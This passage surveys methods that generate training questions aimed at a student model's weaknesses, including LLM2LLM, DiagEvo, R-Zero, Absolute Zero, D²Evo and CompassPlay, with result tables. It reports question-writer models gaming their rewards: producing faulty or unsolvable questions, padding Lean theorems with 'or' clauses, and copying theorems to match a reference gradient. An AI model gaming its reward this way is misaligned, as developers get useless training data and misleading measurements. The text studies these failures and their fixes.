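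A small classifier first sorts the instructions into 33 kinds of task. In the new mix, mathematics and logical reasoning each make up a sixth of the data, and code writing and debugging each make up a twelfth. The other kinds share the remaining half equally. Yue and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning and coding keep improving with more data, while role-play improves only slowly after the first few hundred examples. The proportions are the same for every student, regardless of where a particular student is weak.

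The teacher also writes fuller responses for some kinds of task. For a question about the order in which five people finished eating apples, the original response was only "C, A, B, D, E". In the new response, the teacher works out the order of three people, then of the other two, and combines them, which gives the student some reasoning to imitate as well as an answer.

Hard instructions have a weight of 30% in the first of three rounds, 50% in the second and 70% in the third. The remainder comes from the Alpaca instructions that the filter left out, so the student keeps practising simple tasks. ChatGPT adds 59,000 new examples to the original 11,000 over the three rounds.

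The contributions of the different parts were uneven. These are results for LLaMA2 7B:

| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 52,000 | 2.28 | 5.07 |
| Selected hard instructions | 11,000 | 4.76 | 6.23 |
| The same with fuller responses | 11,000 | 5.17 | 6.28 |
| Hard instructions and new ones like them | 70,000 | 5.83 | 6.43 |
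| The same with the new mix of tasks and fuller responses | 70,000 | 7.05 | 6.71 |
| Three rounds with a rising share of hard instructions | 70,000 | 7.80 | 6.74 |

Selecting a fifth of Alpaca doubled the win rate, while the three-round curriculum added 0.75 points on AlpacaEval and almost nothing on MT-Bench. That small gain may not be due to the rising share of hard instructions, since the single-round version used only hard ones. A constant mixture of hard and easy instructions might have worked as well, but Yue and colleagues did not test one.

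TAPIR also improved four Qwen1.5 chat models, this time with GPT-4 Turbo as the teacher. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 4.48% to 12.48% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 18.38% to 21.21% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. All four models lost about one point or less on the knowledge test MMLU.

### Going back to the original examples

A developer with a specialised task may start with only a few dozen examples. *LLM2LLM* (Lee, Wattanawong et al., 2024) expanded such small collections by having GPT-3.5 write variations on the examples that the student, Llama 2 7B, got wrong.

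The student trains on the seeds and then answers the same questions. For each question it still gets wrong, the teacher receives the question and its answer and writes one new example that tests the same idea in a different setting. If the student failed the question about the cooler evening, the teacher might write one about an oven at 350 °F that gets 20 °C hotter, with the answer 386 °F. The new examples are added to the training data, and training restarts from the original Llama 2 on the full set. The process runs for ten rounds.

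After training on 74 seed examples from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the student solved 0.99% of unseen problems. After ten rounds and 391 generated examples, it solved 19.56%. With 149 seeds and 802 generated examples, it reached 25.70%, the same accuracy as ordinary training on 1,494 real examples. The gain was smaller when real data was plentiful. With all 7,473 GSM8K examples as seeds, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 41.2%.

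Much of the improvement on the small sets probably came simply from having more data. In a separate experiment with 100 seeds, Lee and colleagues compared several ways of adding examples:

| Method | Added examples | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0 | 1.6% |
| Swapping, inserting and deleting words | 500 | 15.2% |
| ChatGPT's rewordings of all the seeds | 500 | 18.1% |
| More real examples | 471 | 19.9% |
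| LLM2LLM, in one round | 490 | 16.3% |
| LLM2LLM, in ten rounds | 471 | 23.7% |

Even crude changes to the wording brought most of the gain. LLM2LLM scored 5.6 points higher than rewording all the seeds, but it also wrote new problems. The comparison between one round and ten is better evidence for the closed loop, because both versions wrote new problems from the student's failures and only the ten-round version could respond to what the student had learned between rounds.

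Starting the student afresh in every round also mattered. When it continued from the previous round's parameters, its accuracy was only 14.7%. Lee and colleagues suspect it had overfitted to the few seeds. Overfitting would also explain why that version produced only 230 new examples, because a student that has memorised the seeds makes fewer mistakes on them.

### Why LLM2LLM does not build on its own examples

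The student also fails some of the generated examples, but LLM2LLM doesn't ask the teacher for variations on those. Otherwise, the collection would grow very quickly. If there are *n* seeds and the student fails a share *p* of the questions in every round, the size after *j* rounds is:

- with variations on failed seeds only: *n*(1 + *jp*)
- with variations on all failed examples: *n*(1 + *p*)^*j*

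With a failure rate of 50%, the collection would grow to the following multiples of the seed set:

| Rounds | Failed seeds only | All failed examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 57.7 |

After ten rounds, 100 seeds would become 600 examples in the first case and almost 5,800 in the second. Lee and colleagues' experiment had similar results, with ten rounds producing 471 new examples from failed seeds and 4,302 from all failures. Both totals fit an average failure rate of 46% or 47%.

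This process can also multiply the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher writes a question about a freezer at 0 °F that warms by 5 °C, and records the answer as 41 °F. The correct answer is 9 °F, and the teacher has made the student's old mistake. A student that answers 9 °F is now marked wrong, so the faulty question goes back to the teacher as one the student needs to practice. The teacher's next questions may repeat the error.

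Faulty examples are also more likely to be selected. Suppose 10 of 100 generated examples have wrong answers, and the student fails all of these and 40% of the sound ones. Of the 46 failures, 10, or 22%, are faulty, so the share of faulty examples has more than doubled before the teacher writes anything new.

On GSM8K, the version that built on all failures had nine times as many generated examples as the standard version, but its accuracy was only 18.3%, compared with the standard version's 23.75%. On CaseHOLD, a test about legal rulings, the gap was much smaller, with 63.75% for the version that built on all failures and 64.50% for the standard one. Lee and colleagues had seen logical errors in some of GPT-3.5's early examples, and they also suggest that repeated variation moves the data away from the original task.

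Lion builds on its own instructions, since they join the cache pool. It avoids explosive growth by generating exactly 6,000 in each round. ChatGPT also writes a new response to each instruction, so the generator never receives the old response. However, an instruction that makes no sense can still lead to more like it.

### Revising a programming task from the student's attempts

LLM2LLM shows the teacher only that the student failed a question. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also show the teacher how often the student succeeded and what its solutions looked like. The teacher then revises the same programming task several times.

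The teacher starts with a piece of existing code for inspiration. In the main type of task, it writes a Python function, a description and some inputs, and a program runs the function to get the correct outputs. The student sees the description and some of the inputs and outputs, and has to write a function that also works on hidden inputs. The student makes 32 attempts, because Sancaktar and colleagues found that pass rates from eight attempts were too noisy.

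The teacher then receives the task, the pass rate and examples of correct and incorrect solutions. For example, it should make the task harder if the pass rate is above 65% and easier if the pass rate is zero. This continues for six turns, and in each turn the teacher receives only the latest version of the task and its results.

In one example, the student first had to write a program that counts the combinations of dice, numbered 2 to 6, that add up to a given total. For a total of 6 there are four: a single 6, 2 and 4, 3 and 3, and three 2s. The student solved the task in seven of eight attempts, a pass rate of 0.875. The teacher then added a limit on the number of dice. A limit of two, for instance, rules out the three 2s and leaves three combinations. The pass rate dropped to 0.25 because the program now had to keep track of the number of dice as well as the total.

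This method also builds on generated tasks, but a program recalculates the outputs for each version. An arithmetic mistake by the teacher therefore can't become the reference answer for the next version, although the description may still not match the function. After filtering, revising tasks yielded about four times as many usable ones as writing the same number of separate tasks from each seed, partly because the teacher could repair tasks that were invalid or too hard.

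GPT-OSS 120B was both the teacher, at a high reasoning setting, and the student, at a low one. The models later trained on the tasks were different ones with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, and a task that GPT-OSS solves a quarter of the time might be impossible for some of them. Sancaktar and colleagues expect better results from using the model being trained as the student.

Adding 20,000 of these tasks to 25,000 real programming problems still improved the programming results of all three trained models, without increasing the total amount of training. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B, tasks of medium difficulty worked best overall. Easy tasks led to quick early gains but little progress on harder problems, and the student rarely solved hard tasks, so it had few successes to learn from.

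The best order of difficulty also differed from TAPIR's. Going from easy to hard gave fast progress on easy problems, but starting with medium tasks and moving to easier ones gave better results on medium problems. Sancaktar and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes a student's attempts less varied as training goes on. A student that starts with easy tasks may have too little variety left to find solutions to harder ones. TAPIR's student doesn't have to find solutions because it imitates the teacher's.

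### Revising questions about a contract

A similar method works for questions that a program can't mark. *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs* (Grari, Tomoiagă and colleagues, 2025) used it to train LLaMA3-8B on three commercial contracts. A strong model and the student both read a contract and answer the same question. The strong model then describes where the answers differ, suggests how to change the question so that they differ more, and makes the change, using a separate prompt for each step. After several rounds, the final question and the strong model's answer become a training example.

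Grari and colleagues illustrate the aim with an insurance policy. A student might correctly define "subrogation", an insurer's right to recover a payment from whoever caused the damage, because the contract contains the definition. It might still fail to work out whether the policy covers a client who has an accident while hiking abroad, which requires combining several clauses. Revision should make the questions more like the second one.

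The trained student answered 491 questions about the contracts from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks. Its average accuracy depended on the training data:

| Training data | Size in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69.5% |
| Paraphrases of the contracts | 149,000 | 71.9% |
| Hard questions written without feedback | 147,000 | 75.8% |
| EntiGraph, texts about people and things in the contracts and how they are related | 6.7 million | 79.6% |
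| Questions revised with feedback | 96,000 | 82.7% |

The third and fifth rows are the most useful comparison. In both, a strong model wrote difficult questions about the contracts, but it saw the student's answers only in the fifth. The student scored 6.9 points higher in the fifth, with less data. With 491 questions, that gain is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the lead over EntiGraph might be.

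The method could also go wrong if the models disagree because the question is ambiguous or the strong model misread the contract, rather than because the student is weak. The strong model's answer still goes into the training data. But accuracy rose with more rounds of revision, so the revised questions must have been sound often enough to help.

### Keeping a record of causes

In the programming method, the teacher sees only the latest results, so it can miss a weakness that appeared earlier. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiagEvo, which keeps a record of why the student failed. Its question writer also learns from rewards, unlike the prompted teachers above.

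The questions have no reference answers, so the student attempts each one 12 times and its most common answer counts as correct. A small language model, the diagnostician, compares a failed attempt with one that gave the most common answer and finds the first step where the reasoning differs. It then describes the cause of the error without mentioning the question's details.

One question was to solve log₂(*x* − 1) + log₂(*x* − 5) = 3. Algebra gives two candidates, 3 + 2√3 and 3 − 2√3, or about 6.5 and −0.5. Only the first is valid, because the logarithms require *x* to be greater than 5. One attempt included this check, but another omitted it. The diagnostician recorded the cause of the error as failing to check the permitted values after an algebraic step, and filed it under the broader skill of checking conditions.

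A new cause is "active", and the question writer can target it in the next round. Causes behind more failures come up more often. The writer also produces questions without a target, which can reveal new weaknesses. The share of these free questions is:

free share = 1 / (1 + *z*/*k*)

*z* is the number of failures recorded under active causes, divided by the number in the first round, and *k* is a setting. With *k* = 1, half the questions are free when *z* is 1, and three quarters when *z* falls to one third.

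A cause becomes "mastered" when the student's most common answer to each question about it makes up, on average, at least 70% of the student's attempts. New failures can make the cause active again. The question writer can combine an active cause with a mastered one from the same skill, so that the student has to avoid both errors at once.

In the logarithm example, a later question asked for the solutions of √(*x* + 6) = *x*. Squaring both sides gives 3 and −2, but −2 does not satisfy the original equation. The student first accepted both and later rejected −2. Over three rounds, the consistency of its answers to such questions rose from 48% to 66% and then 75%, and this cause of failure then counted as mastered.

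With Qwen3-8B as the student, the average score on five mathematics tests rose from 63.4% to 72.3%. Using only free questions gave 69.5%, and using only targeted ones gave 70.1%. Leaving every cause active, so that the system never stopped targeting a weakness, also gave 70.1%. As in Lion, mixing free and targeted questions worked better than targeting known weaknesses alone.

DiagEvo can accept a wrong answer as correct if the student gives it most often. In the temperature example, the student answered 36.8 in five of eight attempts and gave the correct 68.8 only twice, so DiagEvo would take 36.8 as the right answer. A filter removes questions where the vote is close, but this question would pass because the leading answer needs only 1.6 times as many votes as the next one, and it has 2.5 times as many. Training would then reward the mistake, and the diagnostician would look for the error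 in the correct attempts. Once the student answered 36.8 often enough, the system would record the weakness as mastered.

Wei and colleagues measured how common such wrong answers were, using 200 generated questions per round with answers checked by people. In the fifth round, the student's majority answer was correct on 75% of the questions, compared with 65% for a student trained with only free questions and a simpler filter. DiagEvo's mathematics average peaked in the fifth round and fell to 71.4% over the next two.

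## Training a model to write the questions

Most of the teachers in the last section received new information about the student in their prompts, but their parameters stayed the same. A developer can instead train the question writer on the student's results, so that useful questions become more probable. The prompt then doesn't have to include what is hard for the student, and the writer can be a small model. But training reinforces any question that earns the reward, including ones that are hard only because they are faulty.

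### ReverseGen's pairs of questions

In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) used a method called ReverseGen to train question writers with 3 to 8 billion parameters. ReverseGen first trains the writer on existing questions to produce a new one when shown three others. The writer then generates many questions. A program removes near-duplicates, GPT-4o-mini removes invalid questions, and the student answers the rest. The questions it fails go into one set, and those it answers well go into another.

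The writer then trains on pairs with one question from each set. For the student in the temperature example, a pair might consist of the question about the cooler evening, which it usually fails, and a request to convert 85 °F to Celsius. The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers more often use to teach a chat model which of two responses is better. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the writer produces question *x*, and *P*₀(*x*) the probability under a copy saved before this round of training. If *x*⁺ is the question that the student failed and *x*⁻ is the other one, the loss is:

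loss = −log σ( *β* × [ log(*P*(*x*⁺)/*P*₀(*x*⁺)) − log(*P*(*x*⁻)/*P*₀(*x*⁻)) ] )

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The setting *β*, here 0.1, controls how far the writer moves from the saved copy. The loss falls when the writer becomes more likely to produce the failed question and less likely to produce the other one. At the start, the writer and the copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the failed question and halves that of the other, the bracket is log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.63.

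The developer can repeat this for several rounds, each time testing the new questions on the student. Finally, the student trains on the writer's questions. In the experiments below, the writer was no more capable than the student, so GPT-4o-mini supplied the answers.

### Honesty and mathematics

In one experiment, Li and colleagues wanted the student, Vicuna-7B, to be more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. They counted a question as a failure if the student's ten answers to it varied a lot. They then trained the student on the generated questions, adding "I am unsure" to the answers for the uncertain ones. The main measure was average precision, which is higher when the student is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

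| Training questions | Number | Average precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the knowledge test MMLU | 2,448 | 0.701 | 48.15% |
| From a writer not trained on failures | 2,448 | 0.685 | 44.46% |
| From a writer trained on failures | 2,448 | 0.703 | 44.91% |
| From a writer not trained on failures | 10,000 | 0.729 | 46.80% |
| From a writer trained on failures | 10,000 | 0.763 | 48.03% |

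One round of preference training raised the share of uncertain questions from 14.3% to 23.8%. It also improved average precision by 0.018 with the smaller sets and 0.034 with the larger ones. Generating four times as many questions had a bigger effect, and a writer can do that without learning from failures.

The mathematics experiment gave less support to the method. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 79.89% of the school word problems in GSM8K. It solved 81.44% after training on questions from a writer that had only practised on existing questions, and 80.93% after training on questions from a writer trained on failures. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of the test, the writer trained on failures gave the better result, 59.31% against 59.00%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The comparison may also understate the value of training the writer on failures, because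 Li and colleagues gave both writers questions that the student had already failed as starting points. In a third experiment, the method found weaknesses in chat models' safety training and helped to reduce them.

### When failure is the only goal

One of the generated questions in the honesty experiment gives two cubic polynomials, *f* and *g*, and asks for *f*(*g*(*x*)). The result has degree nine, but the four answers offered are all cubic. The only correct choice is "None", an option Li and colleagues had added for invalid questions. Vicuna chose it once in ten attempts and otherwise spread its answers over the other four options. The question therefore looked useful, although its difficulty comes mostly from a mistake by the model that wrote it.

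Rewarding the writer when the student fails encourages such mistakes. If *p* is the student's pass rate, the average reward is 1 − *p*, which is highest when the student never succeeds. A sound question that the student solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. If the writer leaves out the size of the temperature fall, nobody can solve the question, and it earns 1. Filters help, but with enough training the writer will produce more of whatever faults the filters miss.

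### Rewards based on the pass rate

Later methods usually give no reward for a question that the student never solves. One option is *p*(1 − *p*), the score described earlier, which is highest when half the attempts succeed.

*D²Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a target band instead. A question earns the full reward of 1 if its pass rate, *p*, is between 0.4 and 0.6. Below the band the reward is (*p*/0.4)², and above it ((1 − *p*)/0.4)². Small measurement errors inside the band don't affect the reward, but the reward falls quickly outside it.

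Other methods give higher rewards for harder questions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 − *p*, but gives zero if all attempts fail or all succeed. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies 1 − *p* by a quality score from another model, the guide, and gives zero for unsolved questions and for the easiest 30% of each batch. The table compares these rewards with those in R-Zero (2025), which has a section below, and *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, which targets one to three successes in eight attempts. In the last row, *g* is the guide's score.

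| Reward | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.125 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure alone | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *p*(1 − *p*) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| D²Evo | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-guided self-play | 0 | 0.875*g* | 0.5*g*, or 0 if among the easiest 30% | 0 |

The rows have different scales, so only the pattern within each row matters. Absolute Zero gives a higher reward to a question that the student solves once in eight attempts than to one it solves half the time, whereas D²Evo gives the harder question only a tenth as much as the easier one. Published comparisons of these methods also vary other things, such as the source of the questions, so they do not show which pattern is best.

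Absolute Zero's formula gives the writer more reward for a lower measured pass rate, but none if the student fails every attempt. Almost impossible questions therefore often earn nothing, because sampling error can make their measured pass rate zero. With eight attempts, the expected reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸, which is highest when the true pass rate *p* is about 26%. With 32 attempts, the best pass rate falls to about 11%. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) found a similar optimum, around 20%, for its own reward with eight attempts.

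A question with a nonzero pass rate may still not be worth learning from. The same paper argues that a sufficiently intelligent question writer can win in several ways that teach the student nothing useful.

### One model in both roles

In Absolute Zero, a single model writes the questions and solves them, and learns from both. Each task consists of a Python program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. Suppose the program subtracts 1.8 × *d* from *t*, the input is *t* = 85 and *d* = 9, and the output is 68.8. The model might have to work out the output, find an input that gives 68.8, or write a program that fits several inputs and outputs.

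As the writer, the model is given some of its earlier tasks and has to propose a different one. Running the task's program in Python shows whether it works and provides the correct output. The model then attempts the task several times as the student. The writer's reward depends on the student's pass rate, and the student earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Training updates the model on both roles together.

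Absolute Zero has no stronger teacher, which limits what the student can learn. GPT-4 can write a question about a fact the student doesn't know and supply the answer. In Absolute Zero, new information can come only from running programs. Running them is still useful, because a model can write a program whose output it cannot predict. But this method could not have taught Alpaca that Dar es Salaam is no longer the capital of Tanzania. Zhao and colleagues are more interested in the most capable models, which have no stronger teacher to learn from.

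After training, a general model with 7 billion parameters scored an average of 10.9 points higher on mathematics tests, and a programming model of the same size scored 15.2 points higher, although all the training tasks involved programs. Averaged over programming and mathematics, the trained models scored 1.8 points higher than earlier ones that had learned from tens of thousands of problems people had selected. Larger models gained more. The programming models improved by 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

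It is less clear how much of this comes from training the writer. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter programming model and added a version that learned only from solving tasks. Also rewarding the writer raised average programming accuracy from 55.0% to 56.9% but made little difference in mathematics, where the averages were 48.0% without the reward and 47.7% with it. The version without the reward was a single run, so the comparison is rough. Still, most of the improvement seems to have come from practice solving tasks.

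R-Zero uses two models, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes how they take turns, with each frozen while the other trains. As in DiagEvo, the solver's most common answer counts as correct, and *p* is the share of attempts that give it. The challenger's reward, as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives it, is:

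reward = 1 − 2 × |*p* − 1/2|

The reward is highest when half of the solver's answers agree. The temperature question would earn 0.75, because five of the student's eight answers were the same wrong one. R-Zero also lowers the reward when many questions in a batch have similar wording, and DiagEvo (Wei et al.) keeps this rule. *LongZero* (2026) reports that other researchers have extended this kind of self-play to games and agents.

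### Starting from real problems

R-Zero's writer has no real problems to work from. Zhang and colleagues argue that this limits the variety of its questions. D²Evo instead gives the writer a real mathematics problem with its solution and asks for a new one of similar difficulty. These real problems, called anchors, are ones that the current student solves some of the time. As the student improves, some of the harder problems start to qualify. One model is both writer and student, and as the student it trains on the anchors as well as the new questions.

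The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests:

| Training | Real problems used | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.9% | 47.2% |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 0 | 46.9% | 50.4% |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 46.4% | 52.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on real problems | 19,000 | 49.3% | 52.7% |
| D²Evo, three rounds | 1,400 to 1,700 | 51.4% | 55.3% |

R-Zero peaked at 51.9% with the larger model after one round and then declined, while D²Evo improved in every round. D²Evo also finished a point ahead of SPICE, which bases its questions on documents.

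Unlike R-Zero and Absolute Zero, however, D²Evo used a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, to write the anchors' worked solutions and check the answers to the new questions. Zhang and colleagues also had to start with more real problems than they used as anchors, because the program chose the anchors from a pool of 3,180.

Unexpectedly, the larger student still scored 53.6% when it trained only on the anchors and not on the generated questions. Without any training as a question writer, it scored 51.4%. Writing questions may have improved the model's own problem solving, apart from any benefit of training on them. Using separate models as writer and student, which would prevent this effect, also lowered the score, to 53.1%.

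The writer also improved. Zhang and colleagues compared the student's most common answer to each generated question with GPT-5.2's answer. The answers matched on 36% of the questions from the untrained 8-billion-parameter model and 75% of those from the third-round writer, although the later questions were harder.

### A guide for the question writer

A writer can also produce questions that are valid and of the right difficulty but useless for the developer's purpose. Bailey and colleagues studied this in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter student model to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. For each theorem the student had not yet proved, the writer proposed a related one meant to be simpler. The student then made eight attempts at each.

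A student cannot prove a false theorem unless the checker is faulty, so giving unsolved theorems a reward of zero filters out all the false ones, along with true ones that are still too hard for the student. A single success is stronger evidence that a question is valid with formal proofs than in ordinary mathematics, where the student may have matched a wrong reference answer.

The guide is a third copy of the same model, trained briefly to give its scores in the right format. It scores how relevant the new theorem is to the original from 0 to 5 and how complex its conclusion is from 0 to 4, and checks for unnecessary assumptions. If the complexity is 3 or 4, the total is zero. Otherwise it is:

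*g* = relevance + (2 − complexity) + 1 if there are no unnecessary assumptions

For a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no unnecessary assumptions, *g* is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the theorem is not among the easiest 30% of its batch and the student proves it in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A program then rescales the rewards within the batch.

Without the guide, the writer gradually learned to exploit the reward. Eventually, over 80% of its theorems had conclusions with several alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems. The conclusions also became nearly ten times as long. More of these theorems than before had a pass rate suitable for training the student, but the student proved fewer of the original ones. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results and estimated that the version with the guide would eventually prove 67.1%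 of the theorems, and the version without it 65.5%. The gap is small given that the estimates vary by about 1.1 points, but the version with the guide was also ahead throughout training.

Showing the writer the unsolved theorems mattered more. With neither those theorems nor the guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the 3,323 theorems. Freezing the writer worked better than removing both, but the student soon mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen writer produced.

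With both the guide and the unsolved theorems, the student eventually solved more theorems than a version of the same model with 671 billion parameters. But the large model had only four attempts at each theorem, while the small one had about 1,600 over 200 rounds of training. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 theorems unsolved after 4 million attempts. Self-guided self-play solved almost 10% of these in 8 million attempts, and made steady progress from the start.

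The guide also depended on human judgement. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, looked for flaws in the generated theorems and adjusted the guide's prompt to penalise them. A prompt for a different subject would probably need to penalise different flaws.

### Gradient alignment

*CompassPlay* replaces the guide's opinion with a gradient-based estimate of how much a question would help the student on a chosen set of reference problems. A gradient shows, for each of the student's parameters, how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training reduces the loss by moving the parameters in the direction opposite the gradient. If a new question and the reference problems have similar gradients, training on the question should also reduce the loss on the reference problems.

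Let *G* be the gradient for a new question with a verified solution, and *R* the average gradient for the reference problems. For a small training step of size *η*, the reduction in the reference loss is approximately *η* times the inner product of *G* and *R*, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The reward divides this inner product by the lengths of both gradients:

reward = (*G* · *R*) / (|*G*| × |*R*|)

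This is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a model had only two parameters and the reference gradient was (3, 4). A question with the gradient (4, 3) has an inner product of 24 and a cosine of 0.96. A question with the gradient (20, 0) has a larger inner product, 60, because its gradient is longer, but its cosine is 0.6. In a test with one run for each measure, average mathematics scores late in training were three points higher with the cosine than with the inner product.

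The pass rate still determines which questions are eligible, since the student must solve a question in some attempts but not all. However, two questions with the same pass rate can now earn different rewards.

The main experiment used Absolute Zero's programming tasks and the same 7-billion-parameter model, with 32 competition mathematics problems as the reference. Replacing Absolute Zero's reward with the new one raised average programming accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% and mathematics accuracy from 47.7% to 50.4%, averaged over three runs. The mathematics result varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points for *CompassPlay*.

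Computing the gradients also takes time. A full run took 95 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with 71 for Absolute Zero's reward. After 69 GPU-hours, the lead was only 1.0 point in programming and 0.7 in mathematics. *CompassPlay* also had 32 mathematics problems with correct solutions, which the baseline lacked. These steered the writer towards tasks that help with mathematics, although the student did not train on them directly.

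A more direct way to measure how useful questions are is to train a copy of the student on them and see whether it improves. A method called SOAR does this, and in *CompassPlay*'s version each step needed 16 short training runs. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, more than a full 200-step run with gradients. The student's programming score ended up lower than before training, but this may not reflect a flaw in SOAR, because *CompassPlay* had to rebuild the method without the original code and changed it in several ways.

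In Lean, the new reward had a loophole. The writer received a theorem the student had already proved, and that theorem's proof also provided the reference gradient, so the easiest way to match the gradient was to copy the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. The developers then multiplied the reward by a novelty factor, 1 minus the share of distinct tokens the two theorems have in common. This reduced the share of near-copies to below 0.5%.

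With this correction, the student needed 93 rounds, and 40% fewer GPU-hours, to prove as many theorems as it did in 150 rounds with a reward of 1 − *p*. After 150 rounds, it had proved 2,031 theorems with the correction and 2,010 without it. Each method was run only once, so this difference is weak evidence that the correction lets the student ultimately prove more.

### A probe in place of repeated attempts

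All these rewards require the student to attempt every candidate question several times. That is manageable for short mathematics problems, but one attempt to repair a large software project can take tens of minutes. PROPEL, the method in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, predicts the result instead.

The developer first generates a few thousand tasks and has the student attempt each one eight times. The developer then runs a frozen copy of the question writer on the tasks and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the copy's internal activations whether the student's pass rate is between 1/8 and 3/8. During the writer's training, its reward for a valid task is the probe's score, and it receives a penalty for an invalid one. The student makes no further attempts until the final evaluation.

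The probes were not very accurate. On balanced sets, where guessing would score 50%, they were right between 59% and 66% of the time. Training against them still increased the share of generated tasks in the target band:

| Tasks | Student | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a program from examples | Qwen2.5-3B | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Inferring a program from examples | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3% | 12.6% |
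| Mathematics, after an answer check | Qwen2.5-3B | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics, after an answer check | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Repairing bugs in unfamiliar projects | Qwen3.5-27B | 9.8% | 19.6% |

For the bugs, the student had only three attempts and the target was one or two successes. The result comes from a single training run.

For the programming puzzles, the researchers also trained a writer on the 3-billion-parameter student's actual results. This raised the share to 14.0% using 53,700 attempts, while the probe raised it to 20.0% using 22,600. One possible reason is that the probe gives each task a graded score, while eight attempts give a noisy yes or no.

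The writer also became repetitive. The most common topic, sorting and ordering, made up 32% of the puzzles before training and 74% afterwards. Using the lower score from two probes reduced this to 69%, but also reduced the share of tasks in the band to 17.3%.

The study measured only the difficulty of the tasks and did not train a student on them. A set in which three quarters of the puzzles are about sorting might be of limited use even if every puzzle had the right pass rate. The probe would also become outdated as the student learned, because it predicts the results of the student that made the original attempts.

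### Learning a prompt for symbolic problems

Developers usually can't train a commercial model's parameters, but they can train its prompt. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (Yeo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) does this with GPT-5-mini as the teacher and small Qwen2.5 models as students. Like Auto Evol-Instruct, its method has a model revise the prompt repeatedly, but it uses the student's answers to guide the revisions.

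The teacher also works on equations instead of the text of a word problem. The program SymPy solves the equations exactly, so the teacher does not have to supply the answer. In the temperature example, the original calculation is 85 − 1.8 × 9. The teacher could split the 9 into two parts, *a* and *b*, with *a* + *b* = 9 and *a* = 2*b*, and ask for the temperature after the first part. SymPy would find that *a* is 6 and the answer is 74.2 °F. The teacher then turns the equations into a new story, perhaps about a freezer or a mountain hike.

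The prompt starts as "Modify this program". After each batch of 16 problems, GPT-5-mini reads the student's answers and revises the prompt to make the student fail more often. Other rules limit the problems' length and exclude irrelevant details, because rewarding failure alone would again favor bad questions. The learned prompts included requests for fractions and extra steps. SymPy ensures that the answer to the equations is correct, but the story may not match the equations, so GPT-5-mini also checks the finished problems.

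Yeo and colleagues started from 1,500 GSM8K problems and used four learned prompts to write 6,000 more. These are average scores on seven mathematics tests for the student with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with two kinds of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO:

| Training data | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems only | 51.1% | 51.4% |
| With rewritten word problems, simple prompt | 53.0% | 53.3% |
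| With rewritten equations, simple prompt | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| With rewritten word problems, learned prompts | 53.2% | 52.6% |
| With rewritten equations, learned prompts | 54.3% | 54.7% |

Learned prompts added 1.2 to 2.1 points for equations but little or nothing for word problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems but counts heavily in the averages. Under GRPO, the student trained with learned prompts for equations solved two of them, and the one trained with learned prompts for word problems solved none. Those two problems account for almost half of the 2.1-point gap between the students. With a student twice as large, equations did better under GRPO, at 64.4% against 62.6%, but word problems did slightly better under PPO, at 63.1% against 62.5%.

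Working with equations also made the problems more varied. When the teacher rewrote a word problem about Liza buying butter for cookies, every version kept Liza, the butter and the cookies. Equations contain none of these details, so the teacher had to invent a new story each time. The average distance between the embeddings of ten versions of the same problem was 0.37 with equations and 0.07 with word problems.

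## Whether hard, targeted data make a better student

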